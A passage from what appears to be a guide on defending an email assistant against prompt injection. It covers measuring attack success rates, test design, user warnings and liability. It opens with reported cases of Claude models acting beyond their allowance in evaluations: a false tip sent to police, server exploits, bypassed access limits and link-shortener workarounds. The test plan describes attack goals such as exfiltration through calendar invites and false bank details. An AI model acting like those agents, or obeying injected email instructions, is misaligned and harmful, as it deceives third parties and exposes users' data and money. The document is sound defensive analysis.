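Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and took another nine or ten days to tell the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported that the police say they were told on 7 October. Anthropic says it was 8 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) led with police criticism of the delay, and the department called it "unacceptable".

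The harm was small, partly by luck. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. If the police had received it, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist. The police had no way to find out on their own that software had written the tip, and they didn't know about the incident until Anthropic told them.

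Anthropic said that it informed the department as soon as its technical review was complete. A provider should contact the people affected before its review is complete, even if the full explanation comes later. On 28 September, Anthropic could have told the department that a tip submitted on 18 July was probably false and that details would follow. Fernhill faces the same choice with people who aren't its customers, such as a supplier who receives a false message from the assistant. Fernhill should record every outsider the assistant contacts, and correct a false message before working out why the assistant sent it.

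The police case was one of several. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data restricted by a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved. It withheld the organisations' names and other details at their request and to avoid exposing their weaknesses. That is a sensible way to publish without helping attackers, but it makes the report harder to check.

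Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It built new tools that blocked every disclosed case in testing. A proper retest also includes the harder task of checking whether the tools block cases that differ from those. Comet's first repair shows why this shouldn't be assumed.

### Sharing attacks with other companies

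The email attack on the manager would probably work on other companies' assistants, especially those built on the same model. Fernhill can help by sharing the attack text, the addresses involved, how the attacker hid the instruction and which detectors missed it. It can do this without naming a customer or revealing the stolen messages.

The model developer is the most useful first contact because it can warn its other customers without saying who reported the attack. A national cybersecurity agency can do the same across developers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of the largest developers, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but a company of Fernhill's size isn't a member. Public reports reach everyone, including attackers. They have sometimes prompted competitors to act, if Sahib's account of Brave's influence on Atlas is right.

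Companies sometimes hesitate to share attack information because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Sending a rival the text of a hostile email is very unlikely to be a problem, since it has nothing to do with prices or customers. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 US law added an antitrust exemption for sharing threat information and requires companies to remove personal details that aren't related to the threat. Congress let that law lapse for several weeks in 2025 and has since renewed it for short periods, so a company should check whether it is in force. The EU has no equivalent exemption, although NIS2 encourages companies to arrange to share security information.

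The risk grows when companies move from sharing facts to agreeing on what to sell. Suppose Fernhill and two rivals exchange attack texts and then agree not to offer automatic sending for a year. The agreement might make users safer, but it would also remove a feature they compete on, and a regulator could reasonably object. The legal position is much better if each company reads the same evidence and independently decides to remove the feature.

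Fernhill can keep an exchange safe with a few written rules: participants share technical details of attacks and defences, leave out prices, customers and release plans, and make their own product decisions. Fernhill needs to take the same care with the model developer if it sells its own email assistant, because a report that explains Fernhill's harness in detail also reveals to a competitor how Fernhill's product works.

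## Measuring and publishing the remaining risk

Once Fernhill has repaired the harness, the manager's employer will want to know how likely the next attack is to succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the system do what the attacker wanted. A rate of 2% could mean that the product is hard to attack or that the testers gave up early, so the number means little without a description of the test.

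### How testers produce the rate

Each test case combines an ordinary task with an injected goal. At Fernhill, the task might be "summarise my overnight mail" and the injected goal might be "send the contracts to this address". The tester hides an instruction in one of the emails, runs the assistant and checks whether the contracts arrived. After many runs, the tester divides the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts.

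A provider could truthfully publish very different attack success rates for the same model, depending on how it tests the model. VentureBeat reported such a range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the agent worked through a graphical interface and could reason at length, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

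The number of test cases matters too. Those last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so they may come from as few as 14 scenarios. With only 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval around 57.1% runs from about 33% to 79%.

Three other choices are easier to overlook:

- The injected goals. It is probably easier to make an assistant leave an email out of a summary than to make it forward passwords. A test that includes only blatant thefts will tend to give a low rate.
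- Whether the attacks adapt. A fixed list of old attacks partly measures whether the developer has seen the list. VentureBeat reported that outside testers' success rate against GPT-5 fell from 89% to below 1% within two weeks of patching. The model may have become much safer, or the patches may have fitted those testers' attacks, and only new attacks could settle which.
- Who judges success. Software can check whether a marked file reached the attacker's test server. An AI judge that reads only the conversation may count an assistant that merely promised to send the file, or miss one that leaked it through an image address.

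### Ten attempts and a hundred attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. For 100 attempts, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing, so a low success rate per attempt can still leave users at substantial risk.

Real attempts are not independent. The 1% might be an average over a hundred tasks, one of which always fails while the others never do. An attacker who tried a hundred times on a randomly chosen task would then still have only a 1% chance. Most systems fall somewhere in between, as did Claude Opus 4.5 in a test by the security company Gray Swan that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported:

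| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Adaptive attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from each failure. Outside a laboratory they usually learn less than a tester does, since Fernhill's assistant doesn't send its results to strangers. Fernhill may also notice the first twenty emails and block the rest. But a criminal who finds a wording that works can send it to every user at once, and those attempts are so similar that nearly all of them may fail or most may succeed.

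Providers should state what a published attack success rate counts. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of attempts worked, an attacker who makes 200 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. If the attacker instead succeeded at least once in 0.41% of scenarios, the chance after 200 attempts is 0.41%.

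### Rates for current models

Model developers publish their rates in system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. The figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, German consultancy ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

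*FrontierBreach* is an outside test by the security company PromptArmor. It adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the attackers' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. It is undated but covers Claude Fable 5.2, so it dates from November 2026 or later. It also supplies the figures for Google's Gemini 4.

| Model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Source | Design |
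|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Digital Applied, from Anthropic's card | Coding, adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | The Decoder, from Anthropic's card | 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder, from Gray Swan | General test, after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | ctsd | Attacks in documents, mail attachments and web pages |
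| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | PromptArmor | Long office tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | PromptArmor | Same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | TechRepublic, from OpenAI | Average over OpenAI's test environments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 | PromptArmor | Long office tasks |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | Cross, from OpenAI | OpenAI's October test |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | ctsd | Attacks in documents, mail attachments and web pages |
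| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 | PromptArmor | Long office tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 | PromptArmor | Same |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 | PromptArmor | Same |

Opus 5 has four rates between 0% and 10%, and all of them may be accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost nine times worse in PromptArmor's test than in OpenAI's.

PromptArmor's figures are comparable because every model ran the same test at the same "medium" effort setting. Chance would not easily explain Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Fable 5.2, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could well be noise. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 210, which would fit 42 cases run five times each. If so, the uncertainty is probably larger than the margins of error, since repeated runs of one case tend to end alike. PromptArmor also advertises its high success rates against leading models, so its test is better for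 ranking them than for estimating everyday risk.

It is also fair to compare a model with its predecessor on the same test. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On PromptArmor's, it fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Models have become much harder to attack within a few months.

OpenAI's 2.87% and Gray Swan's 2.0% do not show that the models tested are nearly equal. Even the order of models is unreliable. Opus 5 beats GPT-6 Astra in ctsd's figures but trails it slightly in PromptArmor's. The drop in OpenAI's own figure from 3.77% to 2.87% shows an improvement only if the two tests were equally hard. They may not have been, because OpenAI generated the direct attacks on GPT-5.6 with an AI model trained to find them, and such an attacker can improve between tests.

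OpenAI's most impressive figure is irrelevant to Fernhill. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, but Fernhill's attackers write emails.

Both developers have since published cards for newer models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Anthropic's new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The developers' own figures in the table therefore describe older models, so a company choosing a model now should start with the new cards.

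### Why a developer's rate doesn't carry over to a product

Anthropic measured the 0% for Opus 5 in its own software, whereas Fernhill would run the model with different standing instructions, tools and mail. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that Opus 5's safety results were consistently better with the instructions Anthropic uses on claude.ai than without them, and that Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards. Anthropic describes this gap for harmful requests from users, so its size may differ for injected instructions. Still, a provider that replaces those instructions has changed part of what Anthropic tested.

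The tools also differ, so a browser test doesn't cover a calendar invitation that carries stolen text, and a coding test doesn't cover an invoice with false bank details. The harm from a successful attack depends on permissions. The product can also be safer than the model. If Fernhill's harness blocks outgoing mail during a summary, the model could obey the attacker in one run out of ten and no message would be sent.

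TechRepublic adds that the probability of a breach in real use also depends on how many attacks arrive, so OpenAI's percentages don't measure it. If 3% of attacks succeed and ten arrive each day, Fernhill can expect a successful attack about every three days. A campaign of 1,000 emails would produce about 30 successes.

### The test Fernhill should run before launch

Fernhill needs to test the whole assistant, with its real tools and settings, on mailboxes full of invented data.

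1. Choose 12 common tasks, such as summarising mail, answering a supplier and preparing for a meeting.
2. Choose five goals for the attacker: send mail to an outsider, leak text through a calendar invitation or image address, put false bank details in the answer, hide an email from the user, and save a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory. This makes 60 combinations.
3. Set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Fernhill might refuse to launch if any data leaves, and require a repair or a specific warning for every other goal that succeeds.
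4. Give testers who didn't build the defences up to 20 attempts at each combination, and let them read the log after each failure and change the attack.
5. Run everything twice, once with the detectors and harness limits off and once with them on. The difference shows what Fernhill's own protections add.
6. Let software judge the result where it can, by putting a unique code in each test email and searching for it at the attacker's address. If only an approval request stopped the attack, record that separately.
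7. Run 200 ordinary tasks with no attack. An assistant that refuses everything has a 0% attack success rate and no customers.

The attack runs number at most 2,400. At 20 cents a run, they would cost less than $500. An invented result might look like this:

| Attacker's goal | Broken within 20 attempts, protections off | Broken within 20 attempts, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Send mail to an outsider | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
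| Leak text by calendar or image | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Put false bank details in the answer | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Hide an email from the user | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Save an instruction in memory | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| **All goals** | **30 of 60** | **9 of 60** |

The overall rate of 15% doesn't show the most useful result, that the protections stopped every theft but only some of the false and incomplete answers. Finding no thefts in 24 combinations is still consistent with a true theft rate as high as about 12%, so Fernhill's confidence that it can prevent theft should rest mainly on the fixed rules in the harness. The test checks those rules for obvious gaps.

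Passing the test justifies an initial release to a small group of users. Anthropic first released its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned from them to build safeguards before offering the agent to all paying users.

### After every model change

Fernhill has to repeat the test whenever the model or its tools, permissions, standing instructions or detectors change. It should change one of these at a time. If it introduces a new model and a new harness in the same week, it won't know which one caused a worse result. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) used this approach in an "isolated-variable" study of 14 models.

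First, Fernhill runs every attack that has ever worked, ten times each, on the old and the new version. Then testers write fresh attacks for the new version. For a small change to the standing instructions, the first step is probably enough.

A rise from 9 broken combinations to 12 could easily be chance, so the total is a poor basis for deciding whether to release. One new way to send mail to a stranger should stop the release, even if the total has fallen.

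Testing has to be largely automatic. OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 card on 3 August 2026, then published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. A provider that retested after each release would have run four full tests in fifteen weeks.

### Stating the result

The employer's security team needs enough detail to judge the test and to notice what it left out. Fernhill might write:

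> From 30 November to 4 December 2026 we attacked our assistant (harness 39, model 4.2) with all protections on and default settings. Testers tried 60 combinations of an everyday task and an attacker's goal, with up to 20 attempts at each, and changed the attack after every failure. They succeeded in 9 combinations, 2 of them on the first attempt. In 4 of the 9 the assistant gave false bank details, in 4 it hid an email, and in 1 it saved a hostile instruction. No mail or other data left the test accounts, but in 3 combinations only the user's approval screen prevented it. The most likely serious harm is a payment to a criminal's account. We did not test scanned documents, languages other than English and German, or mail from a real supplier's stolen account. These results do not apply if you let the assistant send mail without approval. We will test again when the model changes, and will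 tell you if the results get worse.

The first-attempt figure matters because most users will face one careless attack rather than twenty careful ones. The figure for 20 attempts matters more to a company that a criminal has targeted. Fernhill should show customers both figures and the table of goals.

An end user needs the same facts in fewer words. The manager might read "9 of 60" as a claim that 15% of incoming mail is dangerous, so the statement should begin with what can go wrong:

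> A hostile email can still mislead this assistant. In December 2026, we tested it with normal settings and let testers try each attack up to 20 times. They made the assistant give false payment details or hide an email in 8 of 24 tests. They could not make it send your mail to strangers, although in a few tests only the approval screen stopped it. We did not test scanned documents. We recommend calling the supplier on a number you already have before you pay into a new account.

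This text belongs on a help page that the user can reach from the product, where there is less room for explanation.

### Whether to publish the rate

Publishing the remaining risk helps customers choose. A law firm that can tolerate an occasional incomplete summary, but not a leaked file, could accept Fernhill's result and reject a competitor whose overall rate is lower but includes thefts. VentureBeat wrote that for years nobody measured the risk of prompt injection and security teams treated it as theoretical. Without numbers, it is hard to budget for a risk or to refuse a product because of it.

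Publication should also push suppliers to improve. In its letter to NIST, Anthropic argued that comparable measurements encourage a "race to the top". Rates have fallen quickly since developers began to publish them, but publication may not be the cause, because the developers had other reasons to improve their models.

Anthropic's larger complaint is that the industry has no standard way to measure how much more secure agents are becoming. Without one, it argued, companies in regulated sectors can't make an informed decision to accept the risk. The four rates for Opus 5 support this. A bank that read only one of them could conclude that injection was solved or that one attack in ten gets through, depending on which rate it read.

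Anthropic wants NIST to concentrate on standard tests for models, because controls in a product depend too much on its users and setting. That would leave out those controls, which Fernhill's customers most need to know about. A single test for every email, coding and banking agent is unrealistic, but a standard could still specify what every report must contain: the number of attempts, whether the attacks adapted, which protections were on, who judged success and when. The Frontier Model Forum came closer to this in its own March 2026 letter to NIST, where it asked for repeatable methods and for adversarial tests in highly realistic production environments.

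The best-supported objection to publishing a success rate is that it can give false comfort. After no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, The Decoder suggested in its headline on Opus 5 that Anthropic might have solved prompt injection in browsers. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and PromptArmor's attackers succeeded at five times that rate on office tasks. An employer that sees "0%" may connect the legal department's mailbox, which would increase the damage from an attack that does succeed. A provider can reduce this danger by always publishing the rate with a list of what it didn't test.

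Companies can also make their results look better by choosing easy goals, allowing only one attempt, or training on the test, as the makers of some detectors seem to have done. This puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because Fernhill's 15% after 20 adaptive attempts looks worse than a rival's 2% after one. Publishing Fernhill's first-attempt rate of 3% beside the 15% helps a little. An outside tester with a hidden set of attacks would help more, though a small company may not be able to pay for one every six weeks.

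The worry that publishing helps attackers is weaker. A criminal can learn from a table of goals that false bank details work better than theft, but criminals were already sending fake invoices with hidden instructions in 2026. Fernhill can leave out the text of any working attack, as in its notices to victims, and it should fix serious gaps before it publishes the rate.

On balance, Fernhill should publish the summary and give its customers the full result. A provider worried about being compared with competitors could instead share the result only under a confidentiality agreement. Its customers would still learn about the false bank details, but a buyer choosing between two assistants would have to sign two agreements to compare their results.

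## Warnings, labels and settings for end users

The employer's security team has time to study Fernhill's test results, but the purchasing manager will probably spend only a few seconds on the screen with the "Connect mailbox" button.

### What a user needs to know before connecting

Before pressing the button, the manager needs answers to six questions.

- What can the assistant read and do? Khoo and colleagues argue that laypeople grasp risks more easily when they hear about actions an agent can take. "It can send email in your name" is therefore better than "mail.send permission".
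- How could an attack arrive? People know that a bad email may try to fool them. Few will expect an email they never open to give orders to their assistant.
- What protections exist? The manager needs only the ones that change what to expect, such as the rule that the assistant can't send mail during a summary.
- What do the protections not cover? Khoo and colleagues expect significant risk to remain even after a company has applied several controls, so the answer is never "nothing". At Fernhill it is mainly false bank details and missing emails.
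- How can the user limit access? The choice should be on the same screen, and the user should be able to change it later.
- How does the user stop the assistant and report a problem? Stopping has to work in the middle of a task. Disconnecting has to cancel the assistant's access to the mailbox, because removing an icon would leave the connection in place.

In its March 2026 letter to NIST, Anthropic asked the agency to set out what users should be able to expect before they connect an agent that can act for them. The warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft differ a good deal in how much they leave to the user.

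### OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) announced a standard label for features whose network risks the industry can't yet fully address. OpenAI had already put guidance beside such features, but now wanted users to see the same label in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex, its coding assistant.

OpenAI described the labelled features as a short list but didn't publish the list in the announcement. Its example was internet access for Codex. On the settings screen, a developer sees the label, an explanation of the risks and advice on when such access is appropriate. The developer can also use this screen to restrict Codex to approved websites and certain types of web request. This is a good arrangement because a developer who takes the warning seriously can act on it immediately.

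Another labelled feature is developer mode, which lets ChatGPT read and change data through outside tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* calls it "powerful but dangerous" and tells developers to watch for prompt injection. In an online discussion of the feature, Willison acknowledged that it came with plenty of warnings but doubted that people would take much notice of them.

In February, OpenAI said it would remove a label once security advances had sufficiently mitigated the risks for general use. Its current help page, *Elevated Risk labels*, says only that OpenAI "may" do so once it determines the risks are reasonably mitigated. Neither version includes a test an outsider could apply. Fernhill could do better by promising, for example, to keep a warning about false bank details until two consecutive full tests produce no false details.

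According to the help page, but not the launch post, OpenAI offers labelled features as optional early access, outside its standard representations and warranties (its contractual promises about a product). The label is therefore a contract term as well as a warning, which few people will guess from an orange shield with an exclamation mark.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that uses fixed rules to block routes an attacker could use to get data out of ChatGPT. For example, it limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so ChatGPT can't leak a password by including it in the address of a live page.

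OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, gives these effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies only; results may be old or missing |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not show them and can't fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, an editing workspace | Users can't let it connect to the network |
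| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT can't download them but can use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps, on personal accounts | No live access or changes to data where these conflict with the protections |
| Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

A developer could easily assume that Lockdown Mode covers the last row, internet access for Codex, which was OpenAI's own example of an elevated risk. Developers who turn on the mode still have to restrict that access separately.

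OpenAI says hidden instructions can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file and cause a wrong answer. A similar setting at Fernhill would have stopped the theft but not a summary with false bank details.

At launch, Lockdown Mode was available only on ChatGPT's plans for enterprises, education, healthcare and teachers. OpenAI aimed it at a small group, such as executives and security teams, and said most users didn't need it. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending the setting to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. These users turn it on under Settings and Security, and can turn it off for a single chat. That is convenient, but a person in a hurry may turn it off in a chat where they need the protection.

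In workspaces that a company manages, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. If another role allows something that the Lockdown Mode role forbids, the restriction still applies. The setting doesn't automatically disable every connected app in these workspaces, so administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against using any app the company doesn't trust, and against letting even a trusted app change data where an outsider might see the result. It has no low-risk category, and it rates reading through a trusted app as a medium risk because that still gives an attacker data to steal. By this standard, letting an assistant write calendar invitations to outside guests is a high risk.

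The rules for personal accounts have become less specific. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the setting let connectors use data already copied into ChatGPT but blocked live access and all changes. OpenAI now says the setting blocks live access and changes when they "conflict with its security protections", so users can't predict from this rule which apps will work.

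In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode, and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw on its own servers. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, praises OpenAI for saying plainly that more safety means fewer features, but argues that this trade also obligates the vendor. I agree, and think that obligation should include telling the people who gave up those features when the protection has failed.

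### How Anthropic released its browser agent

Anthropic's Claude in Chrome can read web pages, click and type with the user's existing logins. Anthropic widened access in stages:

| Date | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | About 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, by invitation |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers |
| By March 2026 | All paying users, still as a research preview |
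| Later in 2026 | General release on every paid plan |

The November date comes from Anthropic (2025). When the pilot began, Willison (2025) credited the company in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* with devoting most of its announcement to the security risks. But two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed".

Staged release limits how many people an unknown flaw can harm. But when Claude in Chrome became generally available, users no longer had to approve each action. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that Claude now proceeds by itself when a classifier rates an action as safe. Anthropic supports the change with low attack success rates from its own tests. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

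Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* is the most useful of the three companies' warnings. Its example of an attack is a to-do list or email with invisible text that tells Claude to fetch the user's bank statements. It describes the protections and adds, "The risk is not zero." It lists signs of trouble, such as Claude changing the subject, opening unexpected sites or asking for sensitive information, and tells users who see them to stop the task and report what happened.

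Some of Anthropic's advice is hard to follow. The company strongly advises against using the agent on work accounts with sensitive company data, or on sites that contain other people's personal information. Yet its release announcement promotes the agent for internal dashboards and vendor portals, and almost every mailbox contains other people's personal information. An employee who followed the advice strictly could do little office work with the agent.

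The page is also out of date. The success rate it gives is for Claude Opus 4.8, although the announcement covers newer models, and the page still calls the Chrome version a beta. A warning, like software, needs an owner and a review date.

Anthropic's arrangement for organisations that handle US health records is better because the restriction doesn't depend on anyone remembering a warning. The agent is off by default. Even after the organisation's owner turns it on, it can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default. Anthropic still recommends against using it with regulated data.

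### Microsoft's warnings in Windows

Microsoft's Copilot assistant has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft's position is the closest of the three to Fernhill's. The experimental Copilot Actions feature lets an agent work with a user's files and apps in Windows.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) clearly warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead to data theft or the installation of malware. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. However, doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the computer, including people who never saw the warning.

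In the December 2025 version, users could choose whether each agent could open their files always, only after asking each time, or never. The choice applied to six common folders together, including Documents, Pictures and Music. A user who wanted an agent to sort their music without having access to their documents had to move files first.

The set-up screen is much vaguer than the help page. Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks* quotes the screen's warning that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device". This warning could apply to almost any new software. Someone who reads only this will not learn that the agent can follow instructions contained in a document.

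Microsoft originally told people to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. It later recommended instead that they read the page and understand the implications. Slashdot's *Microsoft Warns Its Windows AI Feature Brings Data Theft and Malware Risks* quotes an Ars Technica reporter who asked how users should keep their devices safe. Microsoft declined to provide details.

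### Whether people notice warnings

Studies of web browsers show that many users heed security warnings, but the share varies widely with the warning's design and subject. In 2008, Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people. When the browser interrupted them with a warning, 79% heeded it, but only one person heeded a warning that didn't interrupt. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, but fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing in either browser.

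Warning people about AI agents may be harder. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on nine realistic tasks, such as managing a simulated mailbox or choosing a job candidate with an agent's help. They planted an attack in every task and didn't present the study as a security test.

Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75.3% had felt confident they could spot AI risks. Technical experts did worse than others in some tasks because they examined how the agent worked and trusted what it produced. If Fernhill's four victims noticed attacks at the same rate, independently of one another, the chance that none of them noticed would be about 70% (0.914⁴ ≈ 0.70).

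In the study, security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because participants took a warning as a sign of openness. Li, Dai and colleagues therefore recommend warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to check. After experiencing an attack, over 90% of deceived participants said they would be more careful. What people say after an experiment is weak evidence of what they will do at work, but a short demonstration of an attack might still teach staff more than a page of text.

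Other studies alert people to the risk before measuring their choices. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, a 2025 study of how people decide what agents may read, first asked participants about privacy and then attached a warning to every permission question. People warned this way are probably more careful than a manager working through the morning's email.

Changing the default may work better than improving the warning. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tested websites that preselected "Do Not Agree" and others where people could reach "Agree" only through "Manage options". Both designs led more people to refuse. Cookies are a much smaller risk than an email agent, but people who miss a warning because they aren't paying attention will often leave a safe default in place for the same reason.

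### Where each message belongs

A user shouldn't need to read a contract to learn how to stop an agent, and a connection screen has no room for test methods. Fernhill could divide its messages like this:

| Place | Main reader | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The employer's lawyers and buyers | Who pays for losses, how fast Fernhill reports an attack, what test results it supplies |
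| Help page | Anyone with a question | Examples of attacks, full limits of the protections, latest test results, review date |
| Set-up screen | The employer's administrator | Which staff get the assistant, what it may access, which settings users can't loosen, whom to call |
| Moment of connection | The end user | What the assistant can do with this mailbox, the main danger, the access choices, how to stop it |

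Every important fact in the contract that affects a user's safety, including warranty exclusions, should also appear somewhere the user will see it.

Administrators need a different message because they choose for other people. They need to know that approving the assistant for the legal department exposes clients' files, and that they must review logs and block risky tools. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes a sensible division of decisions, in which only owners or administrators can add a custom app to a company's workspace and each user must then link their own account before using it. This lets administrators reject a dangerous app, while users can still choose not to connect a particular mailbox to an approved one.

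Some employers will connect every mailbox centrally, so their staff never see a connection screen. In that case, Fernhill should show the notice when each person first opens the assistant, and block access until that person has seen it. It should also show a short notice whenever someone adds a permission. If the manager turns on sending six months later, for example, Fernhill should explain how sending adds to the risk. It should not show the whole notice every morning, because people would learn to close it without reading it.

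### A notice for Fernhill

Before the manager connects a mailbox, Fernhill could show this:

> Our assistant starts by reading new mail only. If you allow more below, it can search your old mail, change your calendar and send email in your name. A stranger can hide instructions in an email, and the assistant might follow them. The assistant can't send anything while summarising, and it asks you before writing to a new address. It can still give you a false summary. In our tests, hostile emails made it show wrong bank details and leave messages out. Before paying into a new account, call the supplier on a number you already have. You can press Pause to stop the assistant at any time, or "This is wrong" beside any answer that looks wrong.

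A typical vague notice might contain the six lines in the first column:

| Vague notice | Fernhill's notice | Difference for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature uses AI and may make mistakes." | It reads new mail, and can search, change the calendar and send if allowed | A misspelt name and a stolen contract could both count as mistakes; the manager can now see what is at stake |
| "Connecting accounts may involve risks such as prompt injection." | A stranger can hide instructions in an email | The manager learns how the attack arrives without having to look up a term |
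| "We use industry-leading safeguards." | It can't send while summarising and asks before writing to a new address | The manager would notice if the assistant broke either rule, but can't check "industry-leading" |
| "Please use caution." | Call the supplier before paying into a new account | The manager knows when to be careful and what to do |
| "Monitor the assistant's activity." | Press Pause, or "This is wrong" | The manager gets controls instead of a second job |
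| "You are responsible for actions taken on your behalf." | No equivalent | The manager can't use this line to prevent anything |

Fernhill's notice leaves out the number of tests, the untested languages and the scanned documents, because those details belong on the help page. The notice also has a commercial cost, since some people who read it will decide not to connect. That will be the right decision for those who handle mail that an assistant shouldn't read.

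Fernhill should test the notice before relying on it. It could show each version to 50 new users and ask them a week later whether an email they hadn't opened could influence the assistant. Groups of 50 will reliably reveal only differences of nearly 30 percentage points or more. Fernhill should also compare how much access each group grants. If people who read the detailed notice grant more, the notice may have reassured them, as warnings did in the study by Li, Dai and colleagues.

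### Whether warnings shift the blame

Critics say all these messages protect the provider. The manager can't prevent the attack, but after a loss the provider can point to a warning the manager accepted.

The companies' terms give the charge some support. Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for all browser actions Claude takes on their behalf, including messages and purchases. OpenAI excludes labelled features from its standard warranties. OODA Loop's *Critics scoff after Microsoft warns AI feature can infect machines* summarises a related complaint that large companies release features before they can understand and contain the dangers.

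A clause like Anthropic's has a legitimate purpose, since someone who tells an agent to send an abusive message should answer for it. But the wording covers "all browser actions" and makes no exception for actions an attacker caused. Fernhill's contract could make users responsible for what they ask the assistant to do, and Fernhill responsible for what the assistant does because of hidden instructions in a stranger's email. Fernhill would then have to pay for some attacks, or insure against them, and would have a stronger reason to prevent them.

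In one experiment, fewer than one in ten people noticed the attack, so telling users to "stay alert" is a poor defence. Some dangers are also too serious for a warning to excuse. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for agents with powerful access to email, banking or company software. I think that goes too far for an assistant that can only summarise, but it is a good reason for providers not to allow unrestricted sending, even with a clear warning.

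Saying nothing would be worse for users, who would face the same risk without knowing it. OpenAI argues that some people are comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide whether and how to take them. That argument is fair if they have a real choice.

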